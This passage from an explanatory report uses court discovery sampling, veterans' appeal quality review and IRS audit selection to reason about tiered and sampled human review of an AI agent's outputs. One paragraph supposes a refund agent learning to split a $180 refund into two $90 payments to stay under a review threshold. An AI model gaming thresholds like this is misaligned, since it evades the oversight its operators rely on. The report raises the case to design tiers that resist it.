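Utah's rule lets plaintiffs get more discovery by claiming more money. After the reform, the share of contested cases in Tier 1, the tier for the smallest claims, fell from 66% to 61%, while the shares in Tiers 2 and 3 rose. Tier 1's share fell from 65% to 52% in general civil cases other than debt collection. It fell most in injury and other tort cases, from 74% to 41%, but the number of contested tort claims had nearly quadrupled, and the new ones may have been larger to begin with.

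Awards are a better test because plaintiffs cannot choose them. The share of judgments in Tier 2 cases outside family law that were for less than $50,000, and so would have fitted within Tier 1, rose from 31% before the reform to 48% after it. Many plaintiffs had apparently claimed more than their cases were worth to get into the higher tier.

Even this evidence is not conclusive. The evaluators put the share of low awards in Tier 2 at 12% for cases filed in the 2008 fiscal year, so that share may have been rising before the tiers existed. More Tier 2 cases also settled after the reform. If the larger claims were the ones that settled, the remaining judgments would be smaller even if nobody had exaggerated.

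Still, the pattern of filings fits deliberate inflation. Only 0.4% of contested cases had an amended claim, and not all of those amendments concerned the tier. The evaluators had expected more amendments, because they thought many lawyers would discover that they were in the wrong tier. Lawyers seem instead to have known the rule and chosen their figure at the start. The evaluators found no evidence that plaintiffs without lawyers inflated their claims, presumably because few knew that a larger claim would bring more discovery.

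Tier inflation is a design flaw, but it is also some of the best evidence that the tiers affected behaviour. Plaintiffs would have had no reason to exaggerate their claims if the Tier 1 limits had not mattered to them.

### Lessons for tiers of AI review

The federal evidence is a reason not to rely on a general instruction to review AI outputs "in proportion to the risk". Judges often neglected a similar instruction, and researchers disagree about whether making it more prominent changed anything. A preset amount of review for each tier is easier to check, because anyone can compare the time a reviewer spent with the time the tier allows.

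Utah's experience suggests that the default will determine what happens in most cases. If the retailer's team gives each refund four minutes of review, few reviewers will ask for longer, whether or not four minutes is enough. The team should therefore test the default, for example by giving a random selection of refunds eight minutes and checking whether reviewers catch more errors. This would provide a side-by-side comparison, which Utah lacked because it changed its rule for everyone at once.

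A reviewer who needs more time should be able to get it easily. If a suspicious refund needs another five minutes, but the reviewer must first spend ten minutes writing a justification for a manager, the reviewer will probably approve the refund without resolving the doubt, or take the extra time and not record it. In Utah, lawyers had to certify a budget to get more discovery, and the judges suspected many of them of avoiding the process.

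The retailer could instead let reviewers extend a check by choosing a reason from a short list, while the software records the extra time. Prior approval may not add much, since Utah's judges granted about 94% of the requests they decided, though they may have granted so many because the paperwork discouraged weak requests. To judge whether prior approval would help, the team can check each week whether the recorded extensions changed any decisions. If reviewers keep extending checks on the same type of refund, that type belongs in a higher tier.

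The team also needs to consider who assigns the tier and what they gain from it. Utah's plaintiffs exaggerated because a higher tier gave them something they wanted. In AI oversight, people will usually be tempted to understate the stakes, since a manager with a deadline wants less review. An AI agent can also understate the stakes without anyone intending it. If a person reviews refunds above $100 and the retailer rewards the agent for resolving complaints quickly, the agent may learn to issue a $180 refund as two payments of $90.

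The safest approach is to base the tier on facts that neither the agent nor the manager can easily change. For example, the software can put every command that deletes data in the top tier, however the agent describes it, and can total the refunds on an order before applying a threshold.

A sharp threshold also increases the reward for misstating an amount. In Utah, one extra dollar on a claim of $50,000 raised the number of written questions allowed from zero to ten. The retailer could avoid such a jump by making the chance of review proportional to the amount. If a $180 refund has an 18% chance of review and a $90 refund has a 9% chance, splitting the $180 refund into two of $90 does not change the expected number of reviews.

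The team could check its tiers regularly, much as the evaluators compared claims with awards. It can pick actions from the lowest tier and add up the losses they eventually caused, including time spent fixing mistakes. It should be suspicious if many losses exceed what the tier allows for, or if an unusual number of refunds fall just below a threshold. It should also repeat the check after a few months, because people and agents may take time to learn where the thresholds are.

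Finally, a time limit needs something to enforce it. If the retailer promises to review contested refusals within a day, a busy team may still neglect the reviews, as Utah's lawyers neglected their certificates. The software can make this less likely by moving any refusal near its deadline to the front of the queue.

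## How do courts set a sample size, and what does that imply for AI outputs?

A team that spot-checks a tier of AI outputs has to decide how many to check. US judges face the same question when one side in a lawsuit holds too many records to search. In several recent cases, the records were people's conversations with AI systems.

### Five backup tapes

Laura Zubulake, an equities trader who earned about $650,000 a year, sued the bank UBS for sex discrimination and retaliation. She wanted emails that survived only on backup tapes. UBS identified 94 tapes that might hold the emails and estimated that restoring the tapes would cost $175,000, not including lawyers' review. It asked the court to make her pay.

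In May 2003, Judge Scheindlin set out seven factors for deciding who should pay for the search in *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg LLC* (Scheindlin, 2003). The most important were how likely the search was to find relevant information and whether that information was available elsewhere. But nobody knew what was on the tapes. Judges in earlier cases had assumed that such searches would find little, and a plaintiff can rarely prove otherwise in advance. Scheindlin therefore ordered what another judge had called a "test run". UBS had to restore five tapes of Zubulake's choice and report the time, the cost and the results.

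The same problem arises in lawsuits about AI. In *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026) describe a "Catch-22" in which people need evidence to justify access to a company's records, but need access to get the evidence. A small first sample is one solution, because it costs little and so needs less justification.

The five tapes held 8,344 emails, of which 1,541 mentioned Zubulake. UBS handed over about 600, and she presented 68 to the court as highly relevant. The work cost $19,003, or about $32 for each email handed over and $279 for each of the 68. UBS now believed that only 77 tapes held relevant data, and it estimated that the other 72 would cost $273,649.

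In one of the emails, Zubulake's manager suggested to an employee how to word a complaint about her. The manager had not kept that message, so it existed only on tape. But none of the 68 emails was direct evidence of discrimination. In her July opinion, Scheindlin concluded that the other tapes might be very valuable, though this was still speculative. She ordered UBS to pay 75% of the cost of restoring and searching them and all of the cost of reviewing the results, which left Zubulake to pay about $41,500.

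The sample was better evidence of cost than of yield. Restoring one tape probably takes about as much work as restoring another, so UBS could reasonably multiply the cost per tape by the 72 remaining tapes. But Zubulake had picked her manager's emails from the five months before UBS fired her, which were probably among the most revealing. Scheindlin presumed that the 68 emails were reasonably representative of all 77 tapes, but nothing in the sample supported that. In Oxbow, the company reviewed a random tenth of the search hits, so the railroads had a sound basis for projecting the total.

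A hand-picked sample is still useful for ruling things out. If the most promising tapes had contained nothing, the rest would hardly have been worth restoring. The online retailer's team could use the same test when it suspects that the agent has misread a new returns policy. Opening the 20 most suspicious refunds would quickly show whether there is a problem, but not how many refunds are wrong.

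### Five million conversations with Claude

Concord and other music publishers sued Anthropic, alleging that Claude infringed their copyright in song lyrics. They wanted to know how people used Claude, and Anthropic had six months of prompts and outputs, from September 2023 to March 2024. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Resolving Discovery Disputes* (2025), Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen did not require a search of all these records, which would have been burdensome and perhaps technically infeasible. She ruled that a statistically significant sample was proportional to the needs of the case.

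Van Keulen also ordered Anthropic to search the full dataset for the 500 songs named in the lawsuit. This gave the publishers a targeted search for what they already knew about and a random sample to learn about the rest. She barred Anthropic from arguing later that the sample did not represent the dataset. An AI oversight team could adopt a similar rule to prevent managers from dismissing a sample because they dislike the result.

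The two sides could not agree on a size. In Concord Music Group and Anthropic's *Joint Discovery Submission Regarding Dispute as to Sampling Protocol* (2025), Anthropic proposed 1 million records and the publishers proposed 24.5 million. They were using essentially the same formula:

*n* = *Z*²(1 − *p*) ÷ (*pE*²).

Here *n* is the number of records to draw, and *p* is the expected prevalence, the share of records expected to have the feature being measured. Both sides used 0.006%, or 0.00006. *Z* depends on the confidence level and is 1.96 for 95%. *E* is the relative margin of error, how far the estimate may be from the true rate as a fraction of that rate. With a 25% margin, an estimate of 0.006% means the true rate is probably between 0.0045% and 0.0075%.

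The formula follows from the way random samples vary. If someone drew many samples of *n* records, the rates they found would have a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), and about 95% of them would be within 1.96 standard deviations of the true rate. Setting 1.96 standard deviations equal to *E* × *p* and solving for *n* gives the formula. With the figures in this case, *Z*²(1 − *p*)/*p* is about 64,000, which leaves only the margin to choose:

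| Relative margin of error | Records needed | Expected hits |
|---|---|---|
| 25% (Anthropic's proposal) | 1.02 million | 61 |
| 11.3% (the court's choice) | 5 million | 300 |
| 10% | 6.4 million | 384 |
| 5% (the publishers' proposal) | 25.6 million | 1,537 |

The publishers' own figure of 24.5 million is slightly lower, perhaps because their expert adjusted for the size of the dataset.

Halving the margin takes four times as many records. For rare events, the number of hits a sample needs is roughly *Z*²/*E*², whatever the prevalence. A 25% margin takes about 61 hits, and the team must keep drawing records until it finds them. A sample of a million records with only six hits therefore gives a much less precise estimate than its size suggests.

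The size of the whole dataset is not in the formula and hardly matters unless the sample is a large part of the dataset. Anthropic argued that the fraction sampled should fall as a dataset grows. It cited one case in which a judge approved sampling 5% of 43,000 people and another in which a judge approved sampling 15% of 13,000. The two samples were similar in size, at 2,150 and 1,950 people. A retailer that checks 9% of every class of AI output would therefore check more outputs than it needs to in its largest classes and too few in its smallest.

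### What the judge had to decide

At the hearing, the publishers' expert accepted margins from 5% to 25% and Anthropic's expert accepted margins from 10% to 50%. Both therefore accepted margins from 10%, which requires 6.4 million records, to 25%, which requires 1.02 million. In the court's *Order on Joint Discovery Submissions* (2025), van Keulen chose 5 million, which gives a margin of about 11.3%. She wrote that this would balance the burden against the needs of the case, but she did not quantify either. The round number suggests that she picked the size first and then worked out the margin.

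An AI error also influenced Van Keulen's decision. Anthropic's side had used Claude to format citations in its expert's written statement, and Claude gave a real article the wrong title and authors. A manual check missed the error. Van Keulen struck out the paragraph containing the citation and took the damage to the statement's credibility into account.

The formula requires a value for *p*, which is the quantity the sample is meant to estimate. The publishers accepted 0.006% only for the sake of the calculation. They argued that some kinds of prompt were much rarer than others, and that a sample of 1 million might miss important ones, such as prompts in which Anthropic's founder used Claude to look for the publishers' lyrics. Anthropic replied that the publishers had accused Claude of infringement on a massive scale and were now treating requests for lyrics as if they were as rare as lightning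 strikes.

Both arguments are statistically sound. If requests for lyrics are common, even the smaller sample measures them well. If a type of request is ten times rarer than the assumed rate, 5 million records will contain about 30 examples and the margin of error will grow to 36%. An event that happens once in 10 million records has a 61% chance of not appearing in the sample. Anyone looking for a single event, like the founder's prompts, should search for it instead of relying on a random sample.

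Anthropic wanted to draw the sample at random from all six months, but Van Keulen ordered 2.5 million records from the 27 days before the lawsuit and 2.5 million from the five months after it began. If people had used Claude equally often throughout, a simple random sample would have included only about 740,000 records from before the lawsuit. Her split makes it easier to compare the two periods, but the margin of error for each is 16%. Anyone who wants a single rate for the six months must weight the two halves by the number of records in each period.

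### Twenty million conversations with ChatGPT

OpenAI soon proposed the same method in New York, where news organisations and authors are suing it for copyright infringement. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang had suggested that people who used ChatGPT to get around a newspaper's paywall might delete their conversations. If so, the surviving logs would underrepresent this use. In June 2025, OpenAI sent the US District Court for the Southern District of New York a *Proposed Order* (2025) for testing this. OpenAI would draw 5 million rows from a month of all conversations and another 5 million from those that users had neither deleted nor marked as temporary, then count how often each sample mentioned the publishers or a paywall. It took the sample size from the Concord case.

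That size was designed to measure one rate, and detecting a difference between two rates is harder. If hits were as rare as in the Concord calculation, each sample would contain about 300, and a gap of up to 48 between them could be due to chance. Suppose a tenth of conversations were deleted or temporary, and these had twice the usual hit rate. The sample of all conversations would then contain about 330 hits instead of 300, and the test would probably miss the difference. Comparing 5 million deleted or temporary conversations with 5 million others would produce about 600 hits against 300, a gap too large to be due to chance.

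The next dispute was about who should see the sampled records. In *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, Wang ordered OpenAI on 7 November 2025 to give the publishers 20 million ChatGPT logs with identifying details removed. She noted that OpenAI had relied on the Concord case for its sampling method, which she called Cochran's formula, but had not explained why she should ignore the later order in that case to hand over the whole sample.

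A week later, OpenAI (2025) replied in a letter that Anthropic had offered its 5 million records unfiltered, so van Keulen never had to rule on the point. In its formal objection, OpenAI (2025) added that more than 99.99% of the 20 million conversations had nothing to do with the publishers' claims. It had proposed searching the sample and handing over only the conversations that involved the publishers, according to the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*.

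OpenAI's distinction between the two cases is fair, and its proposal would have exposed far fewer private conversations. But a search finds only conversations that match its terms, so a search for a newspaper's name could miss an article if ChatGPT had copied it without naming the newspaper. The publishers could not measure how often the search missed copied text without seeing conversations it had left out.

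On 5 January 2026, District Judge Sidney Stein upheld Wang's orders. MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026) quotes his finding that she had adequately balanced users' privacy against the relevance of the logs. According to the National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), he also held that a judge has no duty to order the least burdensome form of discovery. The necessity step in European law would have required Wang to consider milder options, although OpenAI's search would have qualified as one only if it was equally effective.

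Two months later, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs. *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) reports that the logs had only recently come to light. They date from before OpenAI added a filter to stop ChatGPT repeating protected text, according to *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (Bloomberg Law, 2026). The publishers could not have used logs from after the change, however many they had, to measure how often ChatGPT repeated articles before it.

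The publishers have also asked for sanctions, accusing OpenAI of deleting logs and of concealing for two years that it had tools to search ChatGPT's outputs for the publishers' content (Law360, *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*). If the deleted logs differed from the rest, a larger sample of the surviving ones would not correct the resulting bias. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that on 2 November 2026 the parties were still waiting for a ruling that could decide the case without a trial. The samples' effect on the outcome is not yet known.

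### When can reviewers stop looking?

A random sample estimates how common something is. Lawyers reviewing documents for a lawsuit usually want to find the relevant documents rather than estimate how common they are, and they need to know when they have found enough. Similarly, when the retailer discovers that its agent misread the returns policy for a month, it wants to find every customer who lost money.

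Lawyers measure a review's success by recall, the share of all relevant documents that the review finds. They also measure precision, the share of the selected documents that are relevant. Recall is hard to measure because nobody knows how many relevant documents remain among those set aside.

One solution is to check a random sample of the discarded pile. Suppose reviewers have found 900 relevant documents and their software has set aside another 90,000 unread. They read 1,500 of those at random and find three that are relevant. This suggests that the pile contains about 180 relevant documents, so recall is 900 ÷ 1,080, or 83%. But because this estimate is based on only three hits, the pile could plausibly contain anywhere from about 40 to 530 relevant documents, and recall could be from 63% to 96%.

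Reviewers can also track how often they find relevant documents. Modern review software puts the most promising documents first and updates the order as people work. If 60 of the first 100 documents are relevant and each document costs $2 to read, finding a relevant one costs about $3.33. By the time only one in 100 is relevant, finding one costs $200, and the lawyers can ask whether the marginal benefit of another is worth that much. But the software may have ranked a whole type of document too low, perhaps because the writers used code words. Reviewers would then find fewer relevant documents even though important ones remained, so they should check the discarded pile before they stop.

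A recent dispute about generative AI shows how misleading a single recall figure can be. The law firm Redgrave tested two review tools on 45,004 documents about the opioid industry and reported 88% recall for a generative AI tool and 64% for an older machine-learning tool. Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, found that the comparison was unfair. The older tool's selections counted only if junior lawyers agreed they were relevant, but the generative tool's selections counted automatically. When both tools' selections needed the lawyers' agreement, recall was 64% for the older tool and 59.5% for the generative one. Without that requirement, recall was 97% for the older tool and 88% for the generative one.

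These recall figures are also less precise than they look, because they all depend on the 73 relevant documents an expert found by reading a random sample of 1,000. The generative tool's 88% recall has a 95% interval of 78% to 94%.

The lawyers missed far more relevant documents than the older tool did. They read 34,409 documents in the order the tool suggested, and the 10,595 it left out contained only about 3% of the relevant ones, but the lawyers rejected 34% of the documents that the expert considered relevant. Anyone who checked only what the tool left out would have thought the review had found nearly all the relevant documents. A team overseeing AI should therefore also sample the items its own reviewers have cleared.

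The expert rejected 61% of the documents that the lawyers had marked as relevant, but the expert could also be wrong. Cormack and Grossman cite earlier research in which one expert judged the same documents twice. Of the documents marked relevant at least once, between 60% and 81% received that label both times. The retailer should agree on a definition of error before it starts counting.

Stopping at the right point matters as much as the choice of tool. The older tool reached 97% recall by having people read about three-quarters of the documents, which Cormack and Grossman think most courts would consider disproportionate. They recommend a method that learns from 2,000 labelled documents and estimates how recall would rise with further effort, so that lawyers can choose where to stop. The generative tool had only two workable stopping points and no principled way to choose between them.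 Cormack and Grossman helped develop the method they favour, and the test covers only one set of documents, but they used the same data as Redgrave.

### How many AI outputs should a team check?

The sample size depends on how rare the failure is and how precisely the team needs to know its rate. This table applies the formula at 95% confidence:

| True failure rate | Within 50% | Within 25% | Within 10% |
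|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 292 | 1,170 | 7,300 |
| 1% | 1,520 | 6,090 | 38,000 |
| 0.1% | 15,400 | 61,400 | 384,000 |
| 0.01% | 154,000 | 615,000 | 3.8 million |

The retailer's reviewers have time to read 180 replies a day. If 5% contain an error, they can estimate the error rate to within 25% of its true value in about a week. If the rate is 0.1%, the same precision takes 341 working days, and by then the retailer will probably have replaced the agent.

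The sample-size formula doesn't include the loss that an error causes, so the team accounts for the stakes when it chooses how precise the estimate must be. A rough estimate is often enough. For the retailer with 200 refunds a day, checking refunds pays for itself if more than about 0.7% are wrong. If the true rate is around 5%, a sample of 292 refunds will show that it is far above 0.7%. If the rate is closer to 1%, the team would need to sample about 4,700 refunds to be confident that checking is worthwhile. The extra precision is worth paying for only if a lot of money depends on the answer.

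A team often finds no failures in the sample it checks. Statisticians then use the rule of three, which puts the highest plausible failure rate at about 3 divided by the number of checks. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of *n* clean checks in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*.

Zero failures in 300 checks show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 1%. For an agent that sends 2,000 replies a day, that could still mean up to 20 bad replies a day. Zero failures in 3,000 checks lower the limit to 0.1%, or two bad replies a day.

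Under the same rule, higher stakes require more checks. Suppose the retailer will accept an expected loss of $1,000 a day from each kind of bad reply. If each wrong answer about opening hours costs $20, it can tolerate a failure rate of 2.5%, and 120 clean checks are enough. If wrong advice about a child's car seat causes $50,000 of harm on average, the rate must be below one in 100,000. Showing this would take 300,000 clean checks, or every reply the agent sends for 150 days. The retailer would do better to stop the agent from answering such questions.

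These calculations assume that reviewers notice every failure. If they catch only 60%, zero failures in 300 checks are consistent with a true failure rate of up to 1.7%. False alarms are a bigger problem when failures are very rare. At the rate in the Concord case, a million records contain 60 real hits, while a check that wrongly flags 0.1% of the others adds 1,000 false ones. Someone has to confirm each flagged record before the team counts it.

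The team should also fix the number of checks in advance. If it restarts the count after every failure, even an agent that fails 1% of the time will eventually pass 300 checks in a row, after about 1,900 checks on average. But the team should start a new count whenever the retailer changes the model or its instructions.

Rare, high-stakes actions may never provide enough cases. The retailer's agent makes ten changes a day to the production database. Even if reviewers check every change and find nothing wrong, they will need 300 days to show that fewer than one in 1,000 is destructive. The team can collect evidence much faster by running thousands of trial changes on a copy of the database, if the trials resemble the real work.

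## Does checking a sample of decisions make decisions better?

A team can use a sample to estimate how often its AI agent is wrong, but correcting the sample leaves every other output as it was. If the online retailer's reviewers read a random 9% of the agent's replies and fix every mistake they find, about 91% of the mistakes still reach customers. To reduce those mistakes, someone has to use what the reviewers learn, for example by rewriting the agent's instructions. Measuring errors and reducing them are separate purposes, and one US agency tried for years to do both with a single sample.

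### The experiment at the Board of Veterans' Appeals

When the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) turns down a claim, usually for disability compensation, the veteran can appeal to the Board of Veterans' Appeals. A veteran who loses there can go to the Court of Appeals for Veterans Claims. That court often remands the case, sending it back to the Board for more work or a new decision.

In 1998, the Board began having a team of experienced staff attorneys check a random selection of its judges' draft decisions. It wanted to measure its accuracy and reduce the number of cases the court sent back. When the attorneys found a legal error, they wrote the judge a memo. Ho and colleagues note that the memo arrived in time for the judge to correct the draft. Because the selection was random, the reviewed and unreviewed cases should have been alike in every other way, which makes the comparison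 cleaner than any that Utah's discovery reform offered.

Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019), in *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication*, analysed nearly 600,000 cases from 2003 to 2016. The attorneys had reviewed 5–10% of the drafts. Their review had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed or how often the court sent cases back. The researchers describe their estimates as precise, so they probably did not miss a large effect. One of them, David Ames, had run the review office and told Stanford News (*Stanford Research Finds Flaws in Veterans’ Claims System*, 2019) that he had come to suspect the work "was not benefiting veterans".

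Comparing reviewed with unreviewed cases would miss any benefit that reached both. Judges might have written all their decisions more carefully because any draft could be selected, or learned from a memo and avoided the same error later. The court continued to send back most of the cases it received, which suggests that any such benefit was small, but rising workloads could have hidden a larger one.

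### How the Board could report 94% accuracy

The Board reported that 94% of its decisions in 2018 were accurate, although it had decided 62% more cases than the year before. The 94% is the share of sampled drafts in which the Board's own attorneys found no error. The Board now samples about 300 drafts a month, according to *VA Disability Benefits* (2023), testimony from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Sampling error is a minor problem, because a sample of that size gives the annual rate a margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points.

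The attorneys' definition of an error matters much more. *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, written by two of the researchers and published by the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, reports that the attorneys found defective reasoning at one-sixth the rate the court did in the same decisions. When veterans appealed decisions that the attorneys had passed as free of error, the court sent back about three-quarters of them.

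Those appeals alone do not disprove the 94% figure, because appealed cases are probably worse than average. The Board told GAO that veterans appeal fewer than 8% of its decisions. If they appeal 8% and the court sends back 80% of those, the remands amount to 6.4% of all decisions, which is close to the Board's own error rate. But the 94% would then be right only if unappealed decisions contained almost no errors. *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication* (Ho, Marcus and Ray, 2021) reports that the Board study found errors about as common in unappealed cases as in all cases.

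The Board also objects to treating remands as a measure of quality. Most remands follow an agreement between the veteran's representative and the VA's lawyers, without a ruling by a judge, and the court completely reverses only one or two dozen decisions a year. GAO replies that the VA generally agrees to a remand because it accepts that there was an error or that it needs more information. A remand therefore usually means that the decision was not good enough to stand, though it does not prove that the veteran should have won.

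Lenient review would explain why the program had no effect. If the attorneys flag six drafts in 100, the other 94 go out unchanged, including any with faults that the court would later find. The researchers conclude from internal records that the program was probably ineffective by design. Each error an attorney flagged gave a judge the chance to correct a decision, but also lowered the accuracy rate the Board reported to Congress. In *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues argue that the Board used the program to placate Congress with "the appearance of accuracy".

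An organization can also have good reasons to narrow its definition of an error. GAO's *VA Disability Benefits* (2005) listed among the Board's improvements its decision to leave some errors out of its accuracy rate. A retailer might sensibly ignore spelling mistakes when counting its agent's errors. But if the manager whose bonus depends on the error rate also decides what to ignore, the rate may fall while the replies stay the same. The team can guard against this by having someone else set the definition and by comparing the reviewers' verdicts with later evidence, such as refunds the retailer had to correct after a complaint.

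### What the Board did with its reviews

By 2023, the attorneys were looking only for errors that the Board called "undebatable". Most of the team, as well as its chief, had to agree before the attorneys could send a judge a memo, and the judge could ignore it. GAO found that the Board did not track whether judges corrected the errors. Board officials doubted that tracking would be useful, because judges have the final say over what a veteran receives.

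The Board had done little to find out why errors happened. Between 2020 and 2022, 31% of the errors in cases under its newer appeals process came from judges unnecessarily sending cases back to an earlier stage. Officials had theories about the cause but had not formally studied it. The share of errors that came from deciding issues outside the Board's authority fell from about 20% to 4%, and officials could not explain why. One official calculated the accuracy rate, nobody checked the work, and the Board had lost the original data for two of the four years that GAO examined.

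In December 2024, the Board adopted written procedures for calculating the figure, which it now calls a "quality assurance rate". Judges must now also state whether they will correct each error, and officials report that most do. As of March 2025, GAO was still waiting for the Board to analyse the causes of errors and to study whether its judges decide similar cases consistently. The Board had rejected the recommended consistency study as a threat to judges' independence.

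Sampling could do more for the retailer than it did for the Board because an AI agent, unlike a judge, has no independence to protect. If reviewers find that the agent misstates the returns deadline, one change to its instructions can correct every later reply, whereas a memo to one judge may not affect the others. Somebody still has to make that change and check that it worked, so for each type of error, the team could record what it changed and whether the error became rarer in the next month's sample.

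### Checking approvals before payment

The US Social Security Administration uses review mainly to correct decisions. State agencies make the first decisions on disability claims. Federal reviewers check many of the approvals before payments begin and return deficient cases for correction. These reviewers have more power than the Board's attorneys, whose memos were only advice.

By law, the reviewers must check at least half of the approvals for adults. The Social Security Administration's *Annual Report on Social Security Pre-effectuation Reviews of Favorable State Disability Determinations* for the 2024 fiscal year does not explain how they choose which approvals to check. They checked 62% of the approvals that followed a request for reconsideration and 50% of first-time approvals, so the choice is not a uniform random draw. They also returned a slightly larger share of the reconsidered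 cases, 4.7% compared with 4.0%, which is consistent with checking more cases where errors are more common.

The results for the year were:

| Stage | Cases |
|---|---|
| Reviewed | 358,000 |
| Returned to the state agency | 14,700 |
| Expected to change from approval to refusal | 5,700 |
| Expected to remain refusals after all appeals | 3,200 |

The agency estimates that these reviews will cost $74 million and save $919 million over the claimants' lifetimes, or about $12 for every dollar spent. Fewer than one review in 100 leads to a lasting change, but each change saves about $290,000, so the reviews are worth their cost for the same reason as the retailer's checks on database changes. The $12 is an average, and additional reviews would save less per dollar if the reviewers already choose the approvals most likely to be wrong.

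The savings also vary between programs. Reviews of claims under the insurance program, which covers people who have worked and paid contributions, save about $14 per dollar spent. Reviews of claims made only under the program for people with low incomes save about $3. The law requires reviewers to check half of the approvals in both programs.

The reported accuracy depends on what counts as an error. The agency reports that reviewers found no deficiency in 98.3% of favorable decisions under the insurance program, but they returned 4.4% of those decisions as deficient. The 98.3% matches the figures only if "deficient" means that the outcome changed.

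Reviewing approvals cannot find people the state agencies wrongly refused. They have to appeal, and those who are ill or have no lawyer may give up. The savings estimate counts every lasting refusal as a gain, including any mistaken ones. The agency expects appeals to undo about 45% of the reviewers' changes, although some claimants may win with new evidence.

Ho, Marcus and Ray warn that decision-makers may also respond to the imbalance by taking more care over the cases they expect reviewers to check and less over the rest. In the early 1980s, another Social Security program focused its reviews on judges who approved many claims, until lawsuits and political opposition ended it. If the retailer checked only the refunds that its agent approved, it would recover overpayments but miss the customers whom the agent wrongly refused.

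### What a risk score cannot learn

For targeted review, many teams would use risk scores from software that learns from past reviews. If reviewers open only the items with high scores, they won't see a type of reply that the software wrongly scores as low-risk. The next version of the software will then have no evidence that the score was wrong.

*Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication* (2021), official advice from the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), warns that targeted selection may miss problems an agency does not already know about. With random selection, reviewers may spend too much time on cases that are probably fine. It advises agencies to consider combining methods.

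The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) chooses most of the tax returns it audits because they look suspicious, but it has long audited a random sample too. Each year it picks about 15,000 returns at random within groups based on income and other characteristics. It uses these research audits to estimate how much tax people fail to report and to discover new kinds of misreporting. It also trains its main risk score on them, and not on audits chosen using the score, so the training data isn't limited to returns the score already rated as risky.

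Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, used research audits from 2006 to 2014 to simulate other ways of choosing. Each year, the software could pick 600 returns from a pool of more than 10,000. It learned the results of those audits a year later, retrained itself on them and estimated the average underpayment across the whole pool. The researchers repeated the simulation 20 times on different subsets of the data:

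| How the software chose returns | Tax recovered | Bias in the estimate | Spread between runs | Audits that found under $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted underpayment | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| The same, with about 10% chosen at random | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| At random, with better odds for riskier returns | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| Entirely at random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

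Choosing a tenth of the tax returns at random cut the bias by more than half. It also reduced the tax recovered by about 5%, though the confidence intervals overlap, so the true reduction could be close to zero.

Purely targeted selection still recovered the most tax, which is evidence against the strongest version of the warning about risk scores. The software kept selecting a varied mix of returns because its predictions were often wrong and the returns changed from year to year. It had also started with two years of entirely random audits. Henderson and colleagues caution that this accidental variety might not be enough in a larger population. In their data, random audits improved the estimate of the overall problem but did not increase the tax recovered.

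The third method in the table gives every return some chance of an audit and corrects for the unequal odds afterwards. If a return had a one in 100 chance of being audited, its result counts for 100 similar returns. This removes the bias on average, but a few unlikely selections can change the estimate a lot, so a single year's figure could easily be wrong by a third. A retailer that wants a steady monthly estimate of its error rate would need many more checks or more even odds.

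### The price of a random reserve

In the earlier example of a retailer with 600 minutes of review a day, the best plan leaves all 1,000 routine replies unread. Suppose the team takes 60 minutes from refunds and reserves them for reading a random sample of those replies. It checks 20 fewer refunds, which adds $280 a day in expected loss, while reading 60 replies prevents about $19 of expected loss. The reserve costs about $260 a day, or 1% of the $25,400 in expected loss that the original plan prevents.

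Most of that cost comes from the fixed budget. If the retailer can pay someone $40 for an extra hour instead of taking the time from refunds, the reserve costs only $21 a day, which is the $40 minus the $19.

Checking a sample gives the team an error rate for replies that nobody otherwise reads. The team checks 1,200 replies in 20 working days. If reviewers find errors in 2% of them, the sample-size formula gives a range of about 1.2% to 2.8% for the overall error rate, before correcting for errors the reviewers miss. That is precise enough to be useful, because reading replies is worth a reviewer's wage only when more than about 4.2% are wrong.

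The reserve also gives the team a chance of noticing a new fault. Suppose 100 of the daily replies are about warranties, which the risk score rates as safe. A supplier changes its terms, and the agent starts getting half of these replies wrong, at a cost of $20 each, or $1,000 a day. Targeted review never covers them, and customers who don't know the new terms have no reason to complain. With 60 random checks a day, and reviewers who notice 80% of errors, the team has a 91% chance of seeing at least one wrong warranty reply on the first day. The team can then add the wrong replies it finds to the data used to retrain the score.

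For that purpose alone, an hour a day is more than the retailer needs. With a 15-minute reserve, which costs about $65 a day, the retailer would find the same fault about one day later on average. The delay costs roughly $1,100 each time, so the larger reserve is worth its extra $195 a day only if such faults appear about once a week or more. But with the smaller reserve, the retailer would take four times as long to measure the error rate equally well.

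The refunds may need a reserve of random checks too. If the team checks a random sample of refunds, the error rate it finds also applies to the ones it skips. If it selects refunds by risk score, it also needs to check a few of the rest at random.

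## Does concentrating human review on risky AI outputs work?

A team will usually spend its review time on the outputs it considers riskiest, apart from the share it reserves for random checks. The best evidence that this can work comes from a large Swedish breast-screening trial, which gave each of the riskiest scans two human readers and the rest one. But people who approve a coding agent's commands one at a time seem to catch very few of the dangerous ones.

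### Two readers for the riskiest scans

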